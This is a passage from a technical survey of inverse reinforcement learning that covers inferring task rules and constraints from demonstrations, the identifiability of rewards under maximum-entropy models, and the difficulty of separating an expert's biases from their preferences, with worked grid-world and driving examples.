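They also prove that when several nested rules accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest one scores best. With no limit on the candidates, the best-scoring rule would accept only the demonstrated trajectories, so the choice of candidates has to prevent memorization. The result also makes the search faster, because the learner can go from narrow rules to broader ones and skip the slow calculation of r for any broader rule that accepts no additional demonstrations.

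In their test, the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava, and a person gave five demonstrations to convey the rule about drying off. The 930 candidate rules included strange ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search took about 95 seconds, calculated r for 172 candidates and found exactly the right rule. The test was small, with only one target rule, which was certain to be among the candidates.

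The same paper shows why a rule can be more useful than a reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward that led the robot around the lava to a charger. With one charging tile removed, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. A rule against touching lava would still have forbidden that route.

### Accidents and failed attempts

The formula above handles random outcomes as badly as the 2008 maximum-entropy model does. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaced it with one based on causal entropy.

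One test used a single failed demonstration, in which a robot tried to reach a yellow recharge tile while avoiding red lava tiles, but slipped and never got there. The causal model gave the correct rule more than three times the likelihood it gave to "avoid lava" alone, "recharge" alone or no rule. The earlier model ranked the correct rule last, below having no rule.

In a larger test, the robot had ten steps and slipped once in 32 moves on average. It gave six unlabeled demonstrations of the full task, one of which failed because of repeated slips. The table compares each rule with random behavior, using natural logarithms.

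| Rule | Log-likelihood compared with random behavior |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The demonstrations are e¹² (about 160,000) times more probable under the full rule than under the runner-up. A negative score means that a robot following only that rule would be less likely than a random one to move as the demonstrator did. For example, a robot that only had to avoid lava would rarely walk close to it. So the causal model also uses the demonstrator's movements as evidence, whereas the earlier formula used only whether each attempt succeeded.

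This calculation has to consider every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge histories that lead to equivalent situations and prove that the size of the result grows only linearly with the task's length.

### Turning surprise into negative examples

Neither paper gives a method for searching through infinitely many candidate rules. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) considers every rule that a finite automaton can check. It scores each rule by adding the number of bits needed to state the automaton to a measure of how surprising the demonstrations would be if the expert were following that rule. This is essentially Horning's score for grammars, but the search works differently.

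1. Pick an automaton that agrees with the labeled examples collected so far, preferring small ones. There are no labels at the start.
2. Calculate how an expert following that rule would probably behave, and find where the demonstrations depart from this most surprisingly.
3. Take a likely path that branches off at that point, and change its label in the way that makes the demonstrations less surprising.
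4. Add the new label to the collection and repeat. From time to time, go back to one of the best results so far, in case a recent label was a mistake.

Suppose the robot slips into water and then takes a detour to a drying tile. This is surprising under the rule "recharge and avoid lava", because the robot could have gone straight to the charger. The learner therefore labels the direct path a failure because the robot didn't take it. An ordinary algorithm for learning automata from labeled strings can then use this invented negative example.

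On an eight-by-eight grid, the learner started with the lava and recharging rules, saw one unfinished demonstration, and found a good automaton in fewer than six rounds. When it started with no rules and saw two complete demonstrations, it also learned the rule about drying off, and after about 15 rounds it learned that touching lava causes permanent failure of the task. In both cases it found better automata sooner than a search that listed automata from smallest to largest.

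Such a small number of demonstrations can be enough because the learner knows the whole map and has a detailed model of how the expert plans. The preference for short automata also helps a great deal. The learned automata still differed from the true one on sequences of tiles that could hardly occur on that grid, and many of them had exactly the same score. For example, demonstrations on a grid without lava cannot teach the robot to avoid lava.

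Later work reuses this search. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) looks for several small automata instead of one large one, and *L\*LM* (2024) combines demonstrations with a description of the task in ordinary language. *L\*LM* also explains that a demonstration, unlike a positive example in Gold's sense, may break the rule, because the robot can slip or the recording can stop before the task is finished.

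### Forbidding states and actions when the reward is known

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a narrower problem in which the learner already knows the reward, for example that drivers want short trips, and has to infer what is forbidden. The learner compares the observed behavior with that of an expert who pursues the same reward without the constraint, rather than with random behavior.

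In the maximum-entropy model, forbidding a set C of states or actions removes some trajectories from the partition function Z. This lowers it to Z_C and makes every remaining trajectory more probable by the factor Z/Z_C. If none of the N demonstrations violates C, their likelihood is therefore multiplied by

(Z/Z_C)ᴺ.

If any demonstration violates C, the likelihood is zero.

Let q be the share of trajectories that would violate C if the expert were unconstrained. Then Z_C = (1 − q)Z, and the factor is 1/(1 − q)ᴺ. The best constraint removes as much of the expert's expected behavior as possible without removing any demonstration. This is again the least-mass rule, with the unconstrained expert's behavior as the background distribution.

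Here too, if the learner could choose any set of prohibitions, the one that best fit the demonstrations would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry's learner therefore forbids one state, action or feature at a time.

1. For each state, action and feature, calculate the share of trajectories that would involve it at least once under the current model.
2. Set aside those that occur in any demonstration.
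3. Forbid the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Recalculate and repeat, until the best new constraint improves the fit by less than a fixed threshold.

This greedy search may miss the best combination of constraints, but the loss is limited. After two steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would. This minimum is about 70% after three steps, and it stays above 63% however many steps are taken.

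Step 4 measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions. Forbidding C reduces the divergence by log(Z/Z_C), which depends on q but not on the number of demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations changes with the size of the set. With their usual threshold of 0.1, the learner adds a constraint only if it removes at least 9.5% of the remaining probability.

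That keeps the learner from inferring too much from a few demonstrations. But it also means the learner will never forbid anything that an unconstrained expert would do on only 5% of trips, even after a million trips without an instance. The averaged score that Feldman and colleagues tried for grammars had the same flaw. A fixed penalty for each constraint, weighed against the full likelihood as in Horning's score, would let the evidence accumulate.

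### Which constraints a learner can find

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, a shortcut with a total reward of 0 and two longer routes with −1 each. Without constraints, Z = 1 + 2e⁻¹ ≈ 1.736, and the driver should take the shortcut on about 58% of trips. If the shortcut is forbidden, Z_C = 2e⁻¹ ≈ 0.736. Each trip that avoids the shortcut is therefore 1.736/0.736, or about 2.36, times as likely if the shortcut is forbidden as if it is allowed. Five such trips are 2.36⁵, or about 73, times as likely.

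Now suppose all three of those routes are allowed, and the forbidden one is a fourth route with a reward of −6. If it were legal, the driver would take it only about once in 700 trips. Each trip that avoids it multiplies the odds that it is forbidden by only 1.0014, so reaching the same odds of 73 to 1 takes about 3,000 demonstrations. With Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, no number of demonstrations would be enough to infer the constraint.

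This contrast is sharper when the expert is more skilled. If the driver responds twice as strongly to differences in reward, five trips favor forbidding the shortcut by about 2,300 to 1, but it takes nearly 900,000 demonstrations to favor forbidding the unattractive route by 73 to 1.

In practice, the method can learn only about forbidden actions that would otherwise tempt the expert, judged by the reward the learner was given. If that reward is wrong, a route the driver merely dislikes can look forbidden. Horning's learner likewise learns little from the absence of sentences that a rival grammar would rarely produce.

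Missing a constraint on an unattractive action does little harm while the task stays the same, since a robot with the same reward would seldom choose that action either, but it matters when the task changes. In Scobee and Sastry's main test, agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and 100 demonstrations were enough to find most of the constraints. The learner did not learn that moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, because an agent heading right would hardly ever do that. A robot that used the learned constraints to travel toward the top-left corner would have no reason to avoid the move.

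They also tested the method on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide and took the reward from recordings of people crossing the room without the obstacle. The learner correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of the squares it covered as forbidden. Once those were forbidden, the model predicted that few people would enter the others, so forbidding them too would barely have improved the fit. The learner also marked three free squares as forbidden.

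The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so one driver who takes a closed shortcut by mistake gives the correct constraint a likelihood of zero, no matter what thousands of other drivers did. The likelihood for task rules doesn't have this problem, because p can be below 1. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing the requirement in future work.

### Random outcomes, robots and mixed groups of experts

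Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. Otherwise, someone has to decide what obeying a constraint means, since a careful agent can still slip into a forbidden square. One option in their appendix is to assume that people discard recordings in which this happens. If an action has a 20% chance of leading to a forbidden square, a fifth of the attempts are missing from the data, and the learner has to adjust its expected frequencies. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry extended the approach to random outcomes in 2021, using causal entropy. In a causal-entropy model, forbidding a state lowers the value of every action that might lead there, so cautious behavior near the state is also evidence of the constraint.

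Calculating q for each state and action separately is impossible for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints. Then training raises the network's scores for what the expert did and lowers them for what the agent did. An extra term pushes all scores toward 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

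Three of their experiments tested whether an agent could learn to respect the expert's constraints. In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a coin tile. Without constraints, it drove back and forth over a single coin. The other two experiments used simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, whose states have 18 and 113 dimensions. Both earned reward for covering distance, and the area more than three units behind the starting line was off limits. These robots move backward more easily than forward, so the reward encouraged them to enter the forbidden area. In all three experiments, the agent reached the expert's level of performance.

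A rival method based on imitation learning did equally well on these tests, but it did worse when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple moving point and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the constraints from the likelihood method, both robots performed as well as an expert. With those from the rival method, both robots stayed out of the forbidden area but earned even less reward than robots trained without any constraints, which suggests that the rival method's constraints were far too broad. Counting violations can't detect this mistake, because forbidding more can only lower the count.

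All of these methods assume that the experts share one reward. Shah and colleagues, whose grid experiment with two kinds of expert appears in the previous section, drop this assumption. Their method estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each kind of expert, fits a separate reward for each kind, and then forbids unvisited squares when doing so makes the trajectories as a whole more likely. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the neural network. If each square is either right or wrong, these errors amount to about one mistake in every 37, 4 and 3 squares, respectively.

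Separating the two kinds of expert doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Shah and colleagues also compared versions of their method with two kinds of expert and with only one, over 50 sets of demonstrations. The errors were 0.023 and 0.027 respectively, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Both versions learn the reward from the demonstrations, whereas McPherson and colleagues' method takes it as given, so a poorly fitting reward may account for some of that method's errors.

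The choice of threshold had more effect. Shah and colleagues call it arguably the most critical step, because a low threshold makes the method treat squares that the experts merely disliked as forbidden. With a single demonstration, the method forbade too many squares at every threshold they tried. More demonstrations reduced this error, and the highest threshold wrongly forbade the fewest squares.

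### A safe set without an expert distribution

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without knowing the reward or modeling how experts choose. Each constraint limits an average total, such as the minutes per trip that a driver spends speeding. The total is a weighted sum of known features, but the learner doesn't know the weights or the limits.

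Suppose driver A speeds for an average of 4 minutes per trip and never follows other cars too closely, while driver B never speeds but follows too closely for an average of 6 minutes. If both are within the limits, so is anyone who drives like A on half of their trips and like B on the other half, averaging 2 minutes of speeding and 3 minutes of following too closely. This holds whatever the limits are, because the mixture's total is an average of two acceptable totals. The learner therefore accepts every policy whose feature averages are a mixture of the demonstrated ones, and no others.

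This set is as large as it can safely be. A driver who speeds for 3 minutes and follows too closely for 4 is outside it, because there could be a limit that A and B both meet and this driver doesn't. The set even leaves out someone who never speeds or follows too closely, because the learner isn't told which features are harmful. In Gold's terms, the learner guesses the smallest candidate that contains all the examples, as it could with intervals. It doesn't need to infer anything from what is missing, since it accepts only what the demonstrations guarantee.

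The two approaches make opposite mistakes. If nobody in the data crosses a certain bridge, Scobee and Sastry's learner treats the bridge as open, even if it is closed, unless drivers would probably have used it had it been open. Lindner and colleagues' learner, with bridge crossings as one of its features, never crosses the bridge, even if it is open and drivers avoided it only because it was out of their way.

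They also prove that fitting a reward can't always replace a constraint. Suppose a driver likes the carpool lane but may use it on at most half of all days. The best allowed policy is to use it exactly half the time. An ordinary reward can make this policy optimal only if using the lane and not using it are equally good, but then using it every day is optimal too. An agent that maximizes such a reward may therefore break the rule.

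The safety guarantee requires that every demonstrator is within the limits and that the learner knows each demonstrator's feature averages. Estimating those averages from recorded trips again requires a sampling assumption, that the trips are independent draws from each demonstrator's behavior. Suppose there are 10 features, 3 limits and 100 demonstrators, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, so a total cost is at most 10. Lindner and colleagues' bound then implies that about 1,740 trips from each demonstrator are enough to be 95% sure that no accepted policy exceeds a limit by more than 0.5.

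A safe set can still be too small to be useful, and showing that it will grow does require assumptions about the experts. The true safe set has a finite number of corners, and an expert who perfectly maximizes a weighted sum of the features can always do so at one of them. If there are 20 corners and the experts' rewards come from the same distribution as the learner's future tasks, about 2,400 demonstrators are enough for a 95% chance that the learner loses no reward on a new task. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features and limits.

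For experts who are only approximately optimal, Lindner and colleagues assume that the probability of a policy grows exponentially with its expected reward. With the same 20 corners, 10 features and discount, and with exponentials of the reward itself, their formula requires more than 10⁴⁴ demonstrators. It guarantees that the learner eventually succeeds, but it isn't a useful estimate of how many demonstrations a real problem needs.

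Their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a driving simulator, the learner saw only left and right turns at an intersection and then had to drive straight across. It stayed within the limits, and with around 200 demonstrations its policies also earned high rewards. When the program couldn't find a policy inside the safe set, it used a backup controller that stopped the car before the intersection. Agents that used inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. These violations were much more common when the task changed, probably because a penalty large enough for the old reward was too small for the new one.

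## What stays undetermined when the expert distribution is known (from 2021)

Even with unlimited demonstrations and a maximum-entropy model that is exactly right, a learner can't work out the expert's reward. It can find the expert's policy exactly by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. But an action may be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the later rewards it leads to, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two.

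Many rewards can produce the same distribution of expert behavior, so a learner that knows the distribution may still be unable to identify the expert's reward. In language learning, the target is the distribution of sentences or its support, so knowing the distribution is enough unless the learner must also recover phrase structure. Grammars that generate the same distribution of sentences can assign them different phrase structures.

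### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible. Let v(s) be the value of state s, meaning the most an expert who starts there can expect in total, with a bonus for randomness. Let γ be the discount factor, λ the weight on entropy, and T(s′|s,a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the causal-entropy model,

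λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is optimal and v gives the values of the states.

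The proof has to show that the optimal values V for this reward equal v. Let g = (V − v)/λ. The equations imply that exp(g(s)) is a weighted average, over actions, of exp(γ · the average g at the next state). The largest g is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it can't be positive. The same reasoning shows that the smallest g can't be negative, so g is zero everywhere.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because they add up to 1, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknowns and only 300 independent probabilities to determine them.

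Economists had already encountered this problem in the dynamic discrete choice model. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two rewards in that model produce the same choices only if they differ by a term of the form v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

### Two rewards and a closed bridge

Suppose a taxi driver works on the north and south banks of a river. Each hour, the driver has an 80% chance of staying on the current bank and otherwise crosses the bridge. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Setting v to zero on both banks gives one reward that explains this behavior, and changing it to 10 on the south bank gives another.

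| | Plain reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay north | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Cross from north to south | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Stay south | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Cross from south to north | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The second reward works like a refundable deposit. A driver who will be on the south bank next hour pays 9 now and gets back 10 in an hour, which is also worth 9 now. The deposit therefore doesn't change how worthwhile crossing is, so the driver stays 80% of the time under either reward.

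Suppose the bridge closes, and a driver who tries to cross has to turn back. Both actions then leave the driver on the same bank, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. Under the plain reward, the driver still tries to cross 20% of the time. Under the deposit reward, a driver on the south bank tries 99.95% of the time, because each attempt brings a refund without a new deposit. On the north bank, the driver tries only about once in 32,000 hours.

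Adding such a deposit is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, provided that the payment depends on where the agent ends up. Under that condition, a driver who failed to leave the south bank because the bridge was closed would owe the deposit again. But the rewards in the table tie the payment to the attempt. As long as every attempt succeeds, we can't tell from demonstrations whether the expert's payment depends on the attempt or on where the expert ends up.

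### Which uses the ambiguity affects

Whether this matters depends on how the learner will use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what each kind of data leaves undetermined with what each use can tolerate. Any reward that fits is enough for imitating the expert or finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but not always for predicting how the expert would rank two trips. Under the deposit reward, every trip that starts on the south bank earns 10 more than under the plain reward, which could reverse its ranking against a trip from the north.

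Changing the environment creates more ambiguity if the reward can also depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time and has an expected reward of zero. The reward might be 1 for success and −9 for failure, or −1 for success and 9 for failure. If the success rate falls to 80%, the expected reward becomes −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes these −100 and 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the data are consistent with any expected reward. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes this ambiguity, but the deposit reward already has that form and still fails when the bridge closes.

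The expert's randomness helps the learner, but only if it has exactly the form that the learner assumes. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert show which actions are best but not by how much, so they leave far more undetermined. The same is true when people compare trips. If someone prefers one trip to another 73% of the time, the exponential model implies that its total reward is higher by about 1, whereas someone who always picks the better trip reveals only the order.

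### Experts in different environments

The learner could resolve the ambiguity by watching the driver while the bridge is closed. If the driver still tries to cross 20% of the time on both banks, the immediate reward for crossing must be 1.39 lower than for staying. The same difference explains the driver's choices when the bridge is open, so the two banks must have equal values, which rules out the deposit. The reward is then known except for a constant added to every entry, which no behavior can reveal.

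Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward are enough to identify it up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in a suitable way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an easily computed condition. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. Here I is the identity matrix, T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the two experts' transition probabilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount factors. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

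The 2n columns correspond to each expert's unknown values for the n states. The constant keeps the rank below 2n. For the driver with the bridge open and then closed, the matrix is four by four and has rank 3, as required.

A second driver who uses the open bridge but has a different discount factor would also be enough here, because the two drivers would value a deposit and its later refund differently. In general, this works only if the actions differ enough in where they lead.

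Meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. If the second driver's bridge is closed only 1% of the time, the rank is still 3, but on the south bank the deposit reward predicts crossing attempts 20.3% of the time, against 20% for the plain reward. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of observations. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and give a separate condition for that case.

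Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. If the state includes something that no action affects, such as the weather, a driver who receives an extra reward of 5 whenever it rains will behave just like one who doesn't. Rolland and colleagues prove that no set of experts can then identify the reward, even up to a constant. The rain bonus doesn't change the best policy as long as no action can affect the weather. More generally, Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which two experts' data determine the best policy in a third environment without determining the reward.

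Those conditions concern one new environment at a time. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that, for experts like these, a learned reward will work after any small change in the transition probabilities and under any limits on the agent's behavior only if the learner has recovered the expert's reward up to a constant.

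### Assumptions about the reward

With only one expert, the missing information has to come from assumptions about the reward, such as that it depends on the state and not on the action. Two states are linked if different actions from the same state can lead to them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues show that when every action has a deterministic outcome, one expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

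The two river banks are linked, since the driver can reach either from the same place. But no state-only reward explains this driver, because a preference for staying north would mean that the north bank is better, and a preference for staying south would mean the opposite. In this case, the data can at least show that the assumption of a state-only reward is wrong.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses a state-only reward for this reason. It is designed to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. Kang shows that a state-only reward guarantees this separation only if actions also have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

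Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state, following Magnac and Thesmar. In a study of bus maintenance, for example, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost the model specified in advance. If we set the reward for staying to zero on both banks, the driver's policy implies that the reward for crossing is −1.39. Any policy in the model is compatible with some reward of this form, so we can't use the data to test the choice of zero. If the driver's true reward were the deposit reward, the learner would still reproduce the driver's behavior with the bridge open, but would predict crossing attempts 20% of the time after it closed instead of the correct 99.95%.

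Other methods use a mathematical convention to choose a single reward, which need not be the expert's actual reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalization that selects one reward from each set related by shaping. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a reward by least squares and bounds the error in estimating it from a finite sample.

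A known deadline can help identify the reward if the reward stays the same throughout the task. Nothing follows the last step, so the choices there depend only on the immediate rewards and any known final reward. Comparing them with earlier choices can reveal the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the expert can reach every state and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

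If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the task:

1. Find the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain.
2. Start a new stretch just before it, and extend that one backward as far as possible.
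3. Continue to the beginning of the task.

This method provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The paper also considers rewards built from as few features as possible, when the features themselves are unknown. Finding these means minimizing the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so the paper uses an easier approximation. In both cases the preference for simplicity selects the reward, much as Horning's prior selected among equivalent grammars. If the expert's preferences really changed every hour, the learner could still settle on an explanation with fewer changes.

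### How fast the estimates improve

A more common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that one expert is then enough to identify the reward exactly, provided that no combination of the features amounts to shaping. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they study how many demonstrations this takes.

They assume that the demonstrations are independent draws from the expert's distribution and that any change in the weights would change the distribution of trajectories. The squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrations. They measure this error so that a mistake counts more if it has a larger effect on behavior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution and the learned one falls at the same rate if the true reward has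 the assumed form. Halving such a gap then takes about twice as many demonstrations, rather than the four times as many needed under earlier guarantees.

For the commuter with three routes and a fitted weight of −0.42 per mile, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.23 after ten trips and 0.023 after a thousand. The squared error falls by a factor of 100, as the theorem predicts. When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. With random outcomes, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can run fast and be as accurate as the data allow.

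The faster rate doesn't reduce the underlying ambiguity. The same paper proves, for very general state and action spaces, that two rewards give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes that affect only what the expert does with probability zero. For example, if no road leads to an island, demonstrations give no information about rewards there. And if two features differ only by a shaping term, a learner can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction, so the assumption behind the rate fails.

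### A prohibition or a large penalty

Inferring constraints is harder when the reward is unknown too. In the earlier example, the driver had a forbidden shortcut and two longer routes with rewards of −1 each. If the shortcut were legal but had a reward of −20, the driver would take it about once in 360 million trips. The chance that a million trips would all avoid it is 99.7%, so the data would almost certainly look the same as if it were forbidden.

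The penalty and the prohibition lead to different behavior when the task changes. If an urgent delivery adds 25 to the reward for taking the shortcut, a driver with the penalty will take it more than 99% of the time, while a driver who obeys the prohibition never will. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several methods that infer rewards and constraints together, and warns that this can make both much more ambiguous.

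A learner can also infer the wrong reward if it doesn't know that the expert's behavior was subject to a limit. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a limit caps it at 75%. A learner unaware of the limit will infer a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, because an unrestricted expert with that difference would also choose the better action 75% of the time. If the limit is lifted, the learner will still choose that action 75% of the time, while the expert would choose it 88% of the time.

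Knowing the rule corrects this mistake but doesn't determine the size of the reward. Any difference of at least 1.10 would bring the expert up to the limit, so the data can't distinguish a difference of 2 from one of 200. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that whenever a limit constrains the expert, the possible rewards include some that aren't related by shaping.

Experts with different goals can make a prohibition easier to recognize. If hundreds of drivers with different destinations all avoid a bridge, even though it would be by far the quickest route for many of them, a shared rule is a more plausible explanation than hundreds of separate dislikes. Lindner and colleagues build a safe set from such demonstrations, which makes it unnecessary to choose between the two explanations.

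## When experts do not follow the assumed distribution (from 2018)

The previous section assumed that the learner knows exactly how an expert turns a reward into behavior. Real experts don't fit any simple model. A driver who takes a slow road home every Friday may like the view or may keep forgetting about the traffic. A learner that assumes the wrong explanation will infer the wrong reward, and observing more Fridays won't correct the error.

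### Inferring the mistakes along with the reward

One response is to treat the expert's mistakes as unknown too, and infer them from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017, presented at a conference in 2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. They assume the learner already knows the person's whole policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward.

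Any reward can be part of such a split, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The driver's behavior fits each of these explanations perfectly:

- The driver wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for each action actually taken and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
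- The driver gets −1 for each action actually taken and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In Horning's setting, too, many hypotheses fit the data, and a preference for simple ones helped the learner choose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and show why this preference doesn't help here. A computer can always produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations above is the policy plus a short fixed program, so all three are within a few bits of the simplest possible explanation.

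A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. "The driver wants to get home and is fairly good at it" becomes "the driver wants to stay away from home and is very bad at it". Changing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the negative of any reward it is given takes only a few extra bits. Under Horning's kind of prior, a difference of ten bits still means odds of about 1,000 to 1, but the proof doesn't show which explanation is favored. No observation can change those odds, because both explanations make the same predictions.

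These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the three odd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner has to include such details. People's judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which they are asked questions.

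In the previous section, watching the driver while the bridge was closed helped identify the reward. That doesn't help here, because the policy already covers every situation and all the explanations agree on that policy.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

This argument applies only to a learner that has nothing but behavior and a preference for simplicity. It does not apply to the maximum-entropy model, which fixes the planner in advance, although that planner may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker assumptions will be enough. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, which requires some shared assumptions about how wants lead to actions.

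*Human irrationality* (2021) tests one such assumption, that the learner knows which kind of bias a person has. Learners that wrongly assumed noisy rationality inferred rewards very poorly, both in random decision problems and in a driving simulator. Learners that knew the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often did much better even when they had its strength wrong. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because someone had to tell the learner which bias to expect. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

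Another option is to look beyond behavior, because the same behavior can fit two exactly opposite rewards. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he has a pair of tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens.

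If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behavior and stays in when the chance is low. But we would have to assume that a variable labeled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labeled variables, so evidence from inside the head also needs interpretation.

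### Which errors a model tolerates

If the learner has to assume a model of the expert, we need to know how wrong that model can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the expert's policy under the assumed model. An error in the model is tolerable if every reward the learner could find this way is equivalent to the true one. Under their weaker standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

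They compare a model that assumes an optimal expert, the causal-entropy model, and the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, assuming optimal choices afterward.

| Learner's model | Experts for whom it finds the right optimal policies | Experts for whom it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | Only those that fit the model exactly | None |
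| Boltzmann | Any who take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann experts with any temperature |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | Causal-entropy experts with any weight on entropy |

The temperature and the entropy weight determine how strongly the expert responds to differences in reward. If the driver with three routes to work is twice as sensitive as the model assumes, the true differences in reward are half as large as the fitted ones, but the ranking of the routes is the same.

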